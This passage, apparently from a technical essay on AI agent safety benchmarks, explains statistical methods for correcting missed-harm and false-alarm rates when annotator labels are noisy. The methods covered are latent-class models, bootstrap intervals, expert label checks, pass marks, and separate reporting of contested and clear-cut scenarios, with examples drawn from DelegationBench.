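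DelegationBench is probably too small for this method, but a person could read the 15 scenarios on which only B said "hold". If most of them have something in common, such as messages to people outside the company, B is applying a different standard, and an estimated error rate is the wrong thing to report. If they have nothing in common, slips are more likely.

### Remedies and their costs

The most effective remedy is to have experts determine the correct labels for some cases. Erosheva and Joutard, whose chapter is about evaluating tests without a gold standard, say that the best way to evaluate a test is to have one for at least some cases. For a latent-class model, the most useful cases to check are the unanimous ones, because the model gives their labels the lowest probability of error. In DelegationBench, the expected number of wrong labels among the 59 unanimous holds is only about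 0.1 under the model. If experts checked a random 15 of these, the the chance of finding even one wrong label would be one in 40 under the model, so finding one would be good evidence against it. If ten of the 59 were wrong, a random sample of 15 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. Fifteen checks are therefore enough to detect a problem this large, but not to measure it precisely.

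Adding dependence terms to the model takes no expert time but requires more annotators. With four annotators, adding one term per pair in each of the two groups of cases raises the number of unknowns from 9 to 21, while the votes provide only 15 independent values to estimate them from. So the evaluator must decide which pairs to connect, preferably from knowledge of the annotators, because the checks on fit often point to the wrong pair. Two annotators who trained together are an obvious candidate, as are two models from the same developer. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* starts with a model in which four ways of identifying pneumonia in hospital records make independent errors, then refits it with links between particular pairs.

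In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) ran simulations, based partly on real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis, to compare cases where researchers do and don't know which tests share errors. Models that correctly specified which tests shared errors did substantially better than the model that assumed independent errors, although their performance varied. When the researchers instead included every possible link between tests and used a prior that pulls weak links towards zero, the estimates were reasonable if only sick patients' test results were dependent. Under more complex dependence, the calculations often failed to converge. Annotators can share both kinds of error, overlooking some dangers and overreacting to others, so agent benchmarks may well have this more complex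 dependence.

An evaluator with three annotators and no experts can still show how much the answer depends on the assumption. Albert and Dodd recommend reporting "a range of estimates from various models", and DelegationBench's vote counts are enough for a simple version. The calculation assumes that every pair of annotators has the same leftover covariance d, whether holding or proceeding is right, and that there is no further association among all three. Subtracting d from each observed covariance and solving the equations as before gives new values of a and b.

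| Assumed shared error | Wrong hold labels (a) | Wrong proceed labels (b) | Sonnet 5: corrected m | Sonnet 5: corrected f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 3.3% | 5.2% | 34.9% | 17.5% |
| d = 0.01 | 5.4% | 9.5% | 33.7% | 15.1% |
| d = 0.02 | 7.3% | 14.0% | 32.5% | 12.3% |
| Ten unanimous holds are wrong | 14.8% | 5.2% | 28.4% | 17.2% |

A covariance of 0.02 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 to 0.24 between two annotators' errors, which is quite plausible for three students from the same field. A covariance this large more than doubles the estimated share of wrong labels of both kinds. At d = 0.03 the calculation fails because one of the vote patterns would need a negative probability.

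Sonnet 5's corrected missed-harm rate is between 28% and 35% in every row of the table, so its poor result on DelegationBench does not depend on assuming that the annotators err independently of one another. The corrections in all four rows still rely on Sonnet 5's errors being independent of the annotators' errors. If Sonnet 5 made the same mistake as the annotators on the ten scenarios in the last row, its missed-harm rate would be about 42%, well above that range.

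## Confidence intervals that include label uncertainty

Claude Sonnet 5's corrected missed-harm rate on DelegationBench is between 28% and 35%, depending on how many errors we assume the annotators share. Both figures would have been different with other scenarios or other annotators. A confidence interval shows how much a figure could vary for these reasons, but the usual kind accounts only for the choice of scenarios.

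### What an ordinary interval leaves out

Sonnet 5's reported missed-harm rate is 36.5% on 80 hold-labelled scenarios. If each scenario counts as one yes-or-no result, the standard error is √(0.365 × 0.635 / 80), or 5.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 26% to 47%. Pochampally ran each scenario five times, for 400 trials in total. Using 400 in the formula would give a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too small because repeated trials of the same scenario are not independent.

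Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead of a formula. They draw 80 scenarios at random from the 80, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the rate, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends such intervals over significance tests because they give a range of plausible values. The evaluator should draw the same unit that was originally sampled. For example, most of DelegationBench's scenarios come in matched pairs, so drawing pairs is safer.

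An interval of this kind treats the labels as fixed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), on detecting hallucinations in medical text, is a typical recent example. It computes its intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples of the dataset but does not resample the annotators, even though several people annotated part of the data. Such an interval leaves out the chance that other annotators would have chosen different labels. If the evaluator corrects the rate for label error, the interval also leaves out uncertainty about the size of that error and about whether the correction's assumptions hold. Three procedures can add some of this uncertainty, but none tests the assumptions.

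### Resampling cases and annotators together

An evaluator who has several annotators' labels for every case can draw annotators as well as cases:

1. Draw as many cases as the benchmark has, with replacement.
2. Draw as many annotators as the panel has, also with replacement, and use this panel for every case.
3. Take the panel's majority label for each case.
4. Recompute M and F. The number of hold-labelled cases will differ from draw to draw.
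5. Repeat a few thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results.

With three annotators, step 2 can produce only ten distinct panels, and for hold-or-proceed labels those panels give just four different answer keys. If annotator A is drawn at least twice, A's label always wins the vote. Only 6 of the 27 equally likely draws contain all three people, so the other 78% reproduce one person's labels.

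These panels are also worse than the real one. The latent-class estimates for DelegationBench imply that a perfect agent would have a missed-harm rate of 3.3% against the real majority, but 4.6%, 17.1% and 9.2% against A, B and C alone, and an average of 8.7% over the resampled panels. The interval would therefore be too high as well as crude. With three annotators, it is probably better to publish the agent's rates against each of them. Five annotators allow 126 distinct panels and ten allow more than 92,000, so resampling annotators becomes reasonable somewhere in that range.

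Step 2 uses the same panel for every case because annotators carry their habits from case to case. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging long summaries, instead draws new annotators for each item. If annotator B is strict about everything, drawing per item means that B's labels make up about a third of every resample. The results then hardly vary from one resample to the next, even though a panel with two people like B would have produced quite different rates.

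Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how reusing raters across items affects significance tests. They used real ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. One dataset, DICES, has 350 conversations that 123 people all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the difference in accuracy had a p-value of .019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and .045 when they kept the same raters throughout. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same raters had labelled each batch of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

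*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) tests software that looks for faults in a collection of skin photographs, including wrong diagnoses. Three dermatologists checked 400 of the photographs for clearly wrong diagnoses, and their agreement was low, with an alpha of only about .42. The researchers calculated an interval by resampling both the experts and the photographs. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew three experts and 400 photographs with replacement, took the majority label, and scored the software again. The best program, SelfClean, had an average AUC of 56.2%, where 50% is chance, with an interval from 43.5% to 67.2%.

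Most of that width comes from the small number of wrong diagnoses rather than the experts' disagreement. By majority vote, only 33 of the 400 photographs had a wrong diagnosis. With so few positives, a standard approximation for the AUC gives an interval about 21 points wide even if every label is certain, and the published interval is about 24 points wide. Leaving out each expert in turn also changed SelfClean's AUC by less than four points, and SelfClean still ranked first each time.

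The experts mattered more elsewhere in the benchmark, where Gröger and colleagues used their votes to decide how sure the crowd workers had to be before a diagnosis counted as wrong. When they redrew the panel of experts, the number of wrong diagnoses in the full collection ranged from about 5,300 to 6,500. For two other kinds of fault, all 1,000 panels led to the same cut-off. A zero-width interval like this means only that these three experts agreed on the cases that set the cut-off.

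To compare two agents, the evaluator should compute the difference between them within each round. Both agents then face the same cases and panel, so much of the variation cancels. In CleanPatrick, SelfClean's interval overlaps with the other programs' intervals, but we can't tell from the overlap whether SelfClean is better, because a photograph that lowers one program's score may lower the others' too.

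### Refitting the latent-class model

Drawing annotators gives an interval for the reported rate. An evaluator who has corrected the rate with a latent-class model needs an interval for the corrected one:

1. Draw cases with replacement, keeping each case's labels and the agent's decisions together.
2. Refit the latent-class model to the drawn labels, from several starting points, and keep the solution in which the annotators are better than chance.
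3. Compute the mislabelled shares a and b from the new fit, and M and F from the same drawn cases.
4. Correct M and F to get m and f.
5. Repeat, and report the middle 95%.

The model should be refitted in every round, even though this is slower, because reusing a and b from a single fit would treat the two shares as known. In DelegationBench, both shares depend on the third central moment T, which is −0.0123. Its standard error, calculated from the vote counts, is about 0.0099, so zero is well within the plausible range. If T were zero, Sonnet 5's corrected missed-harm rate would be 32.6% instead of 34.9%. Uncertainty in T contributes a standard error of roughly two percentage points and sampling scenarios contributes five or six, for a combined standard error of about six.

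Some rounds will produce extreme values. If T is one standard error lower, annotator A's estimated specificity is 99%, and if T is slightly lower still, the exact formulas give more than 100%. The EM algorithm stops at 100% in such rounds. The evaluator should keep these rounds, because discarding them would make the interval too narrow.

Steps 1 to 5 keep the same annotators throughout. The evaluator cannot simply add a step that resamples them, because a resampled panel could include annotator A twice. The two copies would always agree, so the latent-class model would estimate that they were almost perfectly accurate. The interval therefore applies to these three students' labels and assumes that their errors are independent. When that assumption fails, adding cases narrows the interval around the wrong value, as Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones found in their simulations.

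### Adding the uncertainty of an expert check

If experts have re-labelled a random sample of the hold-labelled cases, the evaluator can estimate a directly. The corrected rate, m = M − aJ, then has sampling error from both the cases used to calculate M and the re-labelled cases used to estimate a.

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers have the same problem. The automated judge grades thousands of answers, and people check a few hundred of its grades to estimate how often it is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that adds the variances from both datasets. The same idea works for the missed-harm rate. With n hold-labelled cases and k checked labels:

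SE(m)² = M(1 − M)/n + J² × a(1 − a)/k

Suppose M is 36.5%, J is about 0.5, and the experts find 6 of 60 hold labels wrong. The estimate of a is 10%, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The correction lowers the missed-harm rate by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 points, to 31.5%. Multiplying the standard error of a by J gives 1.9 points of additional uncertainty in m.

With 80 hold-labelled cases, the standard error from sampling the cases is 5.4 points, and the standard error from label uncertainty is 1.9 points. Variances add, so the combined standard error is √(5.4² + 1.9²), or 5.7 points. The check changes the interval from 26% to 47% to a new range of 20% to 43%, mainly by moving it down 5 points, and widens it only slightly.

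With 2,000 hold-labelled cases, the standard error from sampling alone is only 1.1 points, and the total standard error is 2.2 points. The ordinary interval, 34.4% to 38.6%, looks precise but does not contain the corrected estimate of 31.5%. The interval that includes label uncertainty is about twice as wide, from 27.2% to 35.8%.

| Hold-labelled cases | Standard error of M | Corrected rate, 60 labels checked | Corrected rate, 240 labels checked |
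|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The last two columns both assume that the experts find 10% of the labels wrong. With 60 checked labels, the two sources of uncertainty contribute equally at about 620 hold-labelled cases, or roughly ten cases for every checked label. Beyond that, adding cases does little to reduce the standard error. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 cases lowers it from 2.2 to 2.0 points, while checking another 180 labels instead lowers it to 1.4. Lee and colleagues find the same limit for automated judges. In one of their examples, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 human-checked answers, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number.

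The formula treats J as fixed, which is a simplification because J = (1 − M − F)/(1 − a − b) changes with all four quantities. If the experts also find 2 of 60 proceed labels wrong, and the reported false-alarm rate is 20%, J is 0.50. Letting J vary raises the standard error from 5.7 to 6.4 points with 80 cases, and from 2.2 to 2.5 points with 2,000 cases of each label. The increase is worth including in a published interval, though it doesn't change the pattern.

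A bootstrap includes label uncertainty automatically. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, resamples the test items and the human-checked items separately, then recomputes the whole estimate each time. Like the formula, this method treats the two sets as unrelated samples. If the 60 checked labels are among the benchmark's own 80, the errors in M and a partly cancel, because a benchmark with unusually many wrong hold labels tends to have a high M and a high a. The interval is then somewhat too wide, provided the agent's errors are independent of the label errors.

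The formula needs an adjustment when the experts check only a small number of labels. If they check 60 and find none wrong, it gives a standard error of zero for *a*, even though some of the unchecked labels could be wrong. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one success and one failure to each checked group, which turns 0 of 60 into 1 of 62, or 1.6%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

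They also show that the checked labels need not be split evenly. They start with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then check more of the kind that shortens the interval most. For missed harms, that is the hold labels. In the example, a one-point error in a moves the corrected missed-harm rate by more than half a point, while the same error in b moves it by about 0.06. For false alarms, the evaluator should mostly check proceed labels.

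### Pass marks

Uncertainty about the labels makes it harder to show that an agent passes a test. Suppose a buyer requires a true missed-harm rate below 10%, experts have again found 6 of 60 hold labels wrong, and the agent's true false-alarm rate is known to be 20%. An agent exactly at the limit should have a reported missed-harm rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%, or 17%.

To give such an agent only a 5% chance of passing, the evaluator has to set the pass mark 1.645 standard errors below 17%. With 2,000 hold-labelled cases, the combined standard error is 2.8 percentage points (0.8 from the cases and 2.7 from the label check), so the pass mark is 12.3%. An agent needs a true missed-harm rate of 4.8% to have an even chance of passing. If the evaluator knew that exactly 10% of hold labels were wrong, the pass mark would be 15.6%, and an agent with a true rate of 8.5% would have an even chance.

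*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold of this kind for automated judges. The paper calls the difference between knowing a judge's error rates and estimating them the "Oracle Gap", and reports it in every practical method tested. Here the gap means that agents with true rates between about 5% and 8.5% will often fail a 10% requirement only because the experts checked just 60 labels.

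### When the interval is precise and wrong

All of these intervals assume that the correction is right. Fiedler gives an example in which a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's discrimination was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's, with an interval that included zero. Applying the same correction to both models gave a clearly negative difference in accuracy, although the true difference was positive. The interval for that difference allowed for sampling error in both samples, but not for the change in the judge's accuracy from one model to the other.

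Two agents on the same benchmark share the same labels, so it is legitimate to use one a and one b for both. But one agent may share more of the annotators' errors than the other, for example if developers trained it on ratings by people much like the annotators. Its reported missed-harm rate then leaves out some of its misses, and the correction subtracts aJ as well. Both effects favour that agent, and adding cases makes the result look more certain without removing the bias.

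Low discrimination, meaning a small value of 1 − a − b, is also a warning sign. The correction divides by this value, so the standard error is inversely proportional to it. With 10% and 3% of labels wrong, the effect is mild. If an interval for a + b comes near 1, the labels carry almost no information about the right answer, and the evaluator should not publish a corrected rate. Worst-case bounds on the number of wrong labels don't need the independence assumption, but they are usually much wider.

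### Why drawing labels from the votes does not work

Multiple imputation, another method for including label uncertainty, leaves the distortion in place if the label probabilities don't account for the agent's decision. In this version, the evaluator calculates the probability that holding is right for each case from the annotators' votes alone, then draws a label at random with that probability. After labelling every case, the evaluator computes M and F, and repeats the whole process many times.

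For example, suppose holding is right in 500 of 1,000 cases, the agent is perfect, and each annotator tosses a coin. The votes contain no information, so the probability that holding is right is 50% in every case, and the evaluator draws each label by another coin toss. About 500 cases get a hold label, but holding is right in only half of them. The agent correctly proceeds in the rest, so its measured missed-harm rate is about 50%, the same as it would be against the annotators' own labels. Repeated draws give an interval of roughly 47% to 53%.

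The true rate is 0%, but more cases would narrow the interval around 50%, even though these labels cannot show whether the agent is perfect or useless. Elangovan and colleagues similarly note that an expert may score the same as a random labeller when the reference answers are uncertain enough.

The method fails because it draws labels using only the votes, when the agent's decision is also evidence about the right answer if the agent is any good. In the four DelegationBench scenarios where only annotator A said "hold", the votes give a 35% probability that holding is right. Given Sonnet 5's corrected error rates, that probability rises to 67% if Sonnet 5 also held and falls to 19% if it proceeded. An evaluator who draws labels should use these updated probabilities and recompute the agent's error rates along with the annotators' in each round. This amounts to adding the agent to the latent-class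 model as another rater, with the same assumption that errors are independent.

Scoring the agent directly against the probabilities has the same fault as drawing labels at random, because it gives the average result of those draws. It moved Sonnet 5's rates in the wrong direction. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, recommend scores of this type for medical images, where an image that six of ten experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive case. When they redrew the votes for each image 1,000 times, models' rankings by average precision were significantly more stable under these scores in eight of nine tasks, but rankings by AUC were significantly more stable in only three.

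The scores are more stable because one changed vote can flip a majority label but moves a share of ten votes by only 0.1. They suit an evaluator who wants to know how well a model matches the spread of expert opinion, but they don't estimate how often the model is right.

### A case study in dermatology

The best-known study of this kind, *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), draws its answers from the annotations alone. It examined software that names skin conditions from photographs. The test set has 1,949 cases and 419 possible conditions, according to the companion paper *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). Several dermatologists reviewed each case, and each dermatologist could list several conditions in order of likelihood. The usual practice was to combine the lists into one answer.

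Stutz and colleagues instead used the lists to estimate which sets of probabilities for the 419 conditions were plausible. They drew 1,000 such sets for each case, took the most likely condition in each set as the answer, and checked whether it was among the software's three suggestions. They call the average over all draws "uncertainty-adjusted accuracy".

In at least a quarter of the cases, the most likely condition often changed between draws. In one case, six dermatologists suggested melanoma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and several other conditions. One program's three suggestions included the drawn answer 70% of the time, while another's always did. With a different statistical model of the dermatologists' lists, the first program's figure fell to 52%. Across the whole test set, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws.

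The best and worst of 1,000 random draws typically lie about 6.5 standard deviations apart, so this spread implies a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. The companion paper reports an accuracy of 72.6% for a similar program, which has an ordinary standard error of 1.0 points on 1,949 cases. Combining the two gives a standard error of about 1.2 points. On these figures, uncertainty about the answers widens the interval somewhat, but the choice of cases still matters more.

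The result also depends on a "reliability" value, which sets how far both statistical models trust the dermatologists. The adjusted accuracy falls as trust decreases, and the uncertainty disappears if trust is unlimited. The data do not determine the right value, so Stutz and colleagues sensibly report results for a range of values.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluation seriously overestimates performance. This is convincing as a claim about matching what dermatologists would say, but much less so as a claim about correct diagnosis. A program that suggested only the true condition would lose credit in every draw that produced a different answer, so a fall in adjusted accuracy does not prove that the software is worse than it looked. If its errors are independent of the dermatologists', it may well be better than it looked. Stutz and colleagues state that their method infers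 the answers from the annotations without using the image, and that even unlimited annotators would not guarantee correct answers if the statistical model is wrong.

### More cases or more annotators

An evaluator who can pay for 600 labels could collect one for each of 600 cases or three for each of 200. Published advice on this choice conflicts. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for rankings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

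Much of the conflict disappears once the evaluator decides what to estimate. Suppose holding is right in half the cases and each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, independently. One agent has true error rates of 10% for missed harms and 20% for false alarms, and a second has 15% and 25%. The table shows three ways to allocate 600 labels.

| | 600 cases, 1 label each | 200 cases, 3 labels each | 120 cases, 5 labels each |
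|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference labels | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| First agent's expected M (true rate 10%) | 17.0% | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| Standard error of M, in points | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Typical total error in M, in points | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Difference between the agents' discrimination, in standard errors | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Three labels per case are best for estimating the missed-harm rate, because a single label leaves a distortion of 7 points that adding cases would not remove. One label per case is best for deciding which agent is better, because label error shrinks the difference between the agents only a little and labeling more cases reduces the noise a lot. If annotators tend to make the same errors, three labels remove less of the distortion than the table shows.

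The number of raters Pandita and colleagues found necessary also depends on the measure. Scores that compare the whole spread of opinion often needed 40 to 100 raters per item. Recall, the measure closest to a missed-harm rate, needed 40 in DICES but only one in their other two datasets. The DICES result should probably get more weight here because its raters judged whether conversations were safe, which is closer to the judgment an agent benchmark requires.

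Evaluators also choose how many people do the labelling. Labelling 2,000 cases three times takes 6,000 labels, which could come from three people who each label everything or from thirty who each label 200 cases in changing groups of three. The labels cost about the same, apart from training more people. With three people, the benchmark depends on their particular standards however many cases it has, and an interval can reflect differences among only those three. With thirty, one unusually strict annotator affects a tenth of the cases, and the evaluator can resample the annotators properly. However, each annotator's error rates are then estimated from 200 cases instead of 2,000.

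## Reporting contested and clear-cut cases separately

Adding annotators settles a label only if the people they represent mostly agree. Suppose 60% of competent people would want an agent to hold on some action and 40% would let it proceed. The majority of a random panel of three would choose "hold" 65% of the time, so two such panels would label the case differently 46% of the time. If the agent proceeds, the benchmark records either a missed harm or a correct decision, depending on who was on the panel. The majority of a panel of several hundred would almost always choose "hold", but about 40% of the panel would still disagree.

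### Noise or information

Evaluators have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise. On this view, each case has a right answer, annotators sometimes get it wrong, and the evaluator should remove the errors with better instructions, more votes or adjudication. Every correction method in the earlier sections is based on this view.

Working with crowd labels for medical text, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that a single truth for every item is a myth, and that disagreement between labelers often shows that a sentence is vague. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) extended the argument to how researchers build, train and evaluate language systems, because many items have several plausible answers and a single label hides this.

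The two views imply different missed-harm rates. If disagreement is noise, the rate should cover every case, including the disputed ones, because leaving them out would make the test easier. If disagreement is information, the rate is meaningful only for cases where people agree that the agent should hold. Counting a missed harm when an agent proceeds on the 60:40 action treats the majority's opinion as fact, though it is still useful to know that the agent went against the majority.

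Both views can mislead. An adjudicator who rules that an agent should ask before spending $40 may only be adding another opinion. But the students who said "act" when a scenario left out a necessary fact probably didn't notice it was missing, and treating their votes as a legitimate perspective would preserve a bad label.

How to treat a divided vote also depends on what the benchmark measures, since disagreement is mostly error when labelers apply a written policy but is part of the answer in a survey of opinion. Most benchmarks contain both labeling mistakes and real differences of opinion, so it makes sense to separate the clear-cut cases from the contested ones first, then report missed-harm and false-alarm rates for the clear-cut cases and use a different measure for the contested ones.

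### Sorting by votes

With three annotators, it is unreliable to call a case clear-cut if they all agree and contested if they split. A case that divides people 70 to 30 gets three matching votes 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A clear case on which each annotator has a 5% chance of making a mistake gets a split vote 14% of the time.

Suppose a benchmark has 150 clear cases and 50 contested cases that divide people 70 to 30. On average, 147 cases get a unanimous vote, and 18 or 19 of these are actually contested. The other 53 get a split vote and are grouped as contested, but 21 of them, about two fifths, are clear cases that someone mislabeled.

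These mistakes can badly distort the missed-harm rate on the clear-cut cases. Suppose holding is right in half of the 150 clear cases, and the agent wrongly proceeds on 5% of those. On the contested cases, where 70% of people favour holding, it proceeds 40% of the time. About 81 cases get three "hold" votes, including 17 contested ones, and the agent proceeds on 12% of the 81. This reported rate is more than twice the true 5%, even though nearly every vote on the clear cases was correct.

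More annotators help, but only with a suitable threshold:

| Annotators and rule for "clear-cut" | A 70:30 case passes as clear-cut | A clear case with 5% slips passes as contested |
|---|---|---|
| 3, unanimous | 37% | 14% |
| 5, unanimous | 17% | 23% |
| 5, at most one dissenter | 56% | 2% |
| 10, at most one dissenter | 15% | 9% |
| 20, at most three dissenters | 11% | 2% |

With five annotators, an evaluator can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. With ten, both are fairly uncommon, but the missed-harm rate in the example is still about 8%. The table is also simplified to two kinds of case. On real cases, annotators range from nearly unanimous to evenly split, so the evaluator has to choose how much disagreement makes a case "contested" and should publish that choice.

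### Sorting by stated doubt or expert review

Annotators can also report how sure they are, which takes little effort and provides information that a vote leaves out. But people use confidence scales differently, as DelegationBench's annotators did, and Pochampally neither pools their ratings nor uses them to weight labels. Comparing each rating with the same person's average would help with some annotators, but not with the student who gave nearly every scenario the top rating.

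An annotator's doubt is also an unreliable sign of whether a case is contested. Annotators may be unsure because the case is hard to understand, or sure of an answer that half of their colleagues would reject. It is probably better to ask them whether a competent colleague could reasonably choose the other label. This question is about the case rather than the annotator's confidence, although people may underestimate how many others disagree with them.

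Expert review is slower but can consider reasons as well as votes. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASSEBench, a benchmark of how well language models judge whether agents behaved safely. Experts marked a record as ambiguous if the behaviour was on the border between safe and unsafe, if reasonable people with different tolerance for risk could disagree, or if the agent's intent or the outcome was unclear.

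The third ground is a different kind of problem from the first two. One example is a log that ends before showing the result of a risky action. People might agree completely if they could see the rest, so the evaluator should repair or remove such a record instead of reporting it as a difference of opinion.

A practical compromise is to use votes to select cases for review and have experts decide which are contested. The experts review every case with split votes and a random sample of the unanimous ones, because contested cases with three matching votes would otherwise be missed. At least two experts should sort the cases independently, since what counts as debatable is also a matter of opinion.

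### Keeping the agent's answers out of the sorting

Whichever method the evaluator uses to separate contested cases from clear-cut ones, it must not depend on the agent's answers. Suppose 100 cases have a "hold" label and the agent proceeds on 10 of them. Suppose also that reviewers would call 30% of the cases debatable, both where the agent held and where it proceeded. If they review all 100, 70 clear-cut cases remain, including 7 misses, and the missed-harm rate is still 10%. If they review only the 10 misses, they remove 3 cases and the rate falls to 7 out of 97, or 7.2%. Re-checking only the cases where the agent and the label disagree has the same fault.

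Using an agent's inconsistency across repeated trials as a sign that a case is contested is just as risky. Pochampally's ten models were, if anything, slightly more consistent when the students disagreed. They gave the same response in all five trials on 80.7% of the scenarios where the students split two to one, and on 78.2% of those where the students were unanimous.

The problem also arises, less obviously, when evaluators test automated judges. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to risk in the middle of a task, using language models to judge each response. To check the judges, people labeled 243 samples. On whether an action was safe, the majority verdict of five judges matched the human label in 37 of 38 samples (97.4%) when the judges were unanimous and in 29 of 46 (63.0%) when they were split.

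These results group cases by the judges' votes rather than by agreement among the three human annotators, who were unanimous on 70 of the same 84 samples. The 97.4% is useful for deciding when to trust a unanimous panel of judges, but it does not show how accurate the judges are on cases that people find clear.

The overall agreement figure of 76.5% (173 of 226 samples) has a similar limit, because it omits 17 samples on which the judges tied. Counting those ties as failures to give the right label would lower it to 71.2%.

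### Unanimous and split scenarios in DelegationBench

In DelegationBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did. It matched their majority on 83.5% of unanimous scenarios and 62.0% of two-to-one scenarios. The other nine models also matched the majority less often on two-to-one scenarios, by 18.5 to 31 percentage points.

It is tempting to read this as evidence that models struggle where people struggle. But the labels on split scenarios are also less reliable, and this would produce a gap even if the models were equally good at both. Suppose three annotators choose between two answers and each is wrong with probability ε, independently. A two-to-one majority is wrong if two of them err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε), and right if only one errs, which has probability 3ε(1 − ε)². The share of split majorities that are wrong is therefore:

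3ε²(1 − ε) / [3ε²(1 − ε) + 3ε(1 − ε)²] = ε

Under this model, a two-to-one label is no more reliable than a single annotator's, and the third vote improves the labels overall by creating unanimous cases, whose labels are almost always right.

The students chose among four responses and were not unanimous on 77 of the 156 scenarios. If they disagreed only because of slips, and all the slips on a scenario went to the same wrong response, ε would be about 21%. An agent that is right 83.5% of the time would then match 0.79 × 83.5% + 0.21 × 16.5%, or about 70%, of the two-to-one labels. If the slips were spread evenly over the three wrong responses, they would rarely outvote the right one, so only about 9% of two-to-one labels would be wrong and the agent would match 76% of them.

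Unreliable labels alone could therefore cause a drop of roughly 7 to 14 points, or between a third and two thirds of Flash-Lite's 21.5-point gap. The rest suggests that the split scenarios are harder, or that the students disagreed about what the agent should do and the model's answers matched the minority view. The evidence is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell 31 points, from 72.7% to 41.7%. Because it is less accurate than Flash-Lite, label errors should lower its score by only about 6 to 9 points.

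Splitting the scenarios hardly changes the models' ranking. Flash-Lite is first and GPT-OSS-20B last on both the unanimous scenarios and the rest. The ranking on all 149 scored scenarios correlates at .960 with the ranking on the unanimous ones and at .939 with the ranking on the others.

These agreement figures use all four responses, so they are a poor way to sort cases for missed-harm and false-alarm rates. In 21 of the 70 two-to-one scenarios, all three students wanted the agent to hold and disagreed only about details such as whether it should ask permission or refuse. The same is true of three of the seven scenarios with no majority response. Requiring all three students to choose the same response would exclude these 24 scenarios from the clear-cut group, or 41% of the 59 scenarios with three votes to hold. Sorting on hold or proceed instead gives 59 unanimous hold scenarios, 44 unanimous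 proceed scenarios and 53 split ones.

### What leaving cases out does to a claim

Many researchers handle disputed cases by leaving them out. This can be reasonable, but it changes what the result describes.

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act safely throughout long tasks. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the full record of each run. Two people who could not see its verdicts labelled 216 of these records as safe, unsafe or a technical failure. They agreed on 210, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them on 202 of those (96.2%). Chen and colleagues left out the six disputed records and claim only that the judge is consistent with "unambiguous human judgments".

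That wording is accurate, and the omission makes little difference here. DeepSeek-R1's score on the full sample would be 93.5% if it had been wrong on all six omitted records and 96.3% if it had been right on all six. Publishing the number of omitted records lets readers calculate this range.

The same practice would change DelegationBench much more. Leaving out every scenario without a unanimous response would remove half the benchmark and raise Flash-Lite's agreement from 73.4% to 83.5%. The higher figure would be correct for scenarios on which three students gave the same response, but it would overestimate how often the model matches people on everyday requests, because those include requests that people disagree about.

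The reason for leaving a case out matters as well as the number left out. Shang and colleagues dropped 8 of the 251 samples they had originally chosen for human labelling. Four had unclear user requests, a fault no scoring method could have fixed, and the team also removed those scenarios and similar ones from the benchmark itself. In the other four, the agent's action or reasoning fitted more than one label. Those cases were sound, and dropping them hides how often more than one answer is defensible.

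None of the eight came from the safe-or-unsafe question, so they don't affect the main safety result. Seven came from the 84 samples on what type of action the agent took, where the judges agreed with people on 62 of 76, or 81.6%. Including those seven would have put agreement between 75% and 83%, depending on how the judges did on them. Shang and colleagues also kept each annotator's vote separate from the final label, which preserved the original disagreements.

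Another approach is to study borderline cases as a group. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone-operating agents at 700 moments when the next tap could be safe or unsafe. Two experts classified a sample of the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or useless. They agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones.

Agreement was almost the same in both groups, but 40 actions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. If true agreement on borderline actions were 75%, a result of 85% or higher would still occur about one time in ten. These results also measure agreement about what an agent did, which may be easier to reach than agreement about what it should have done.

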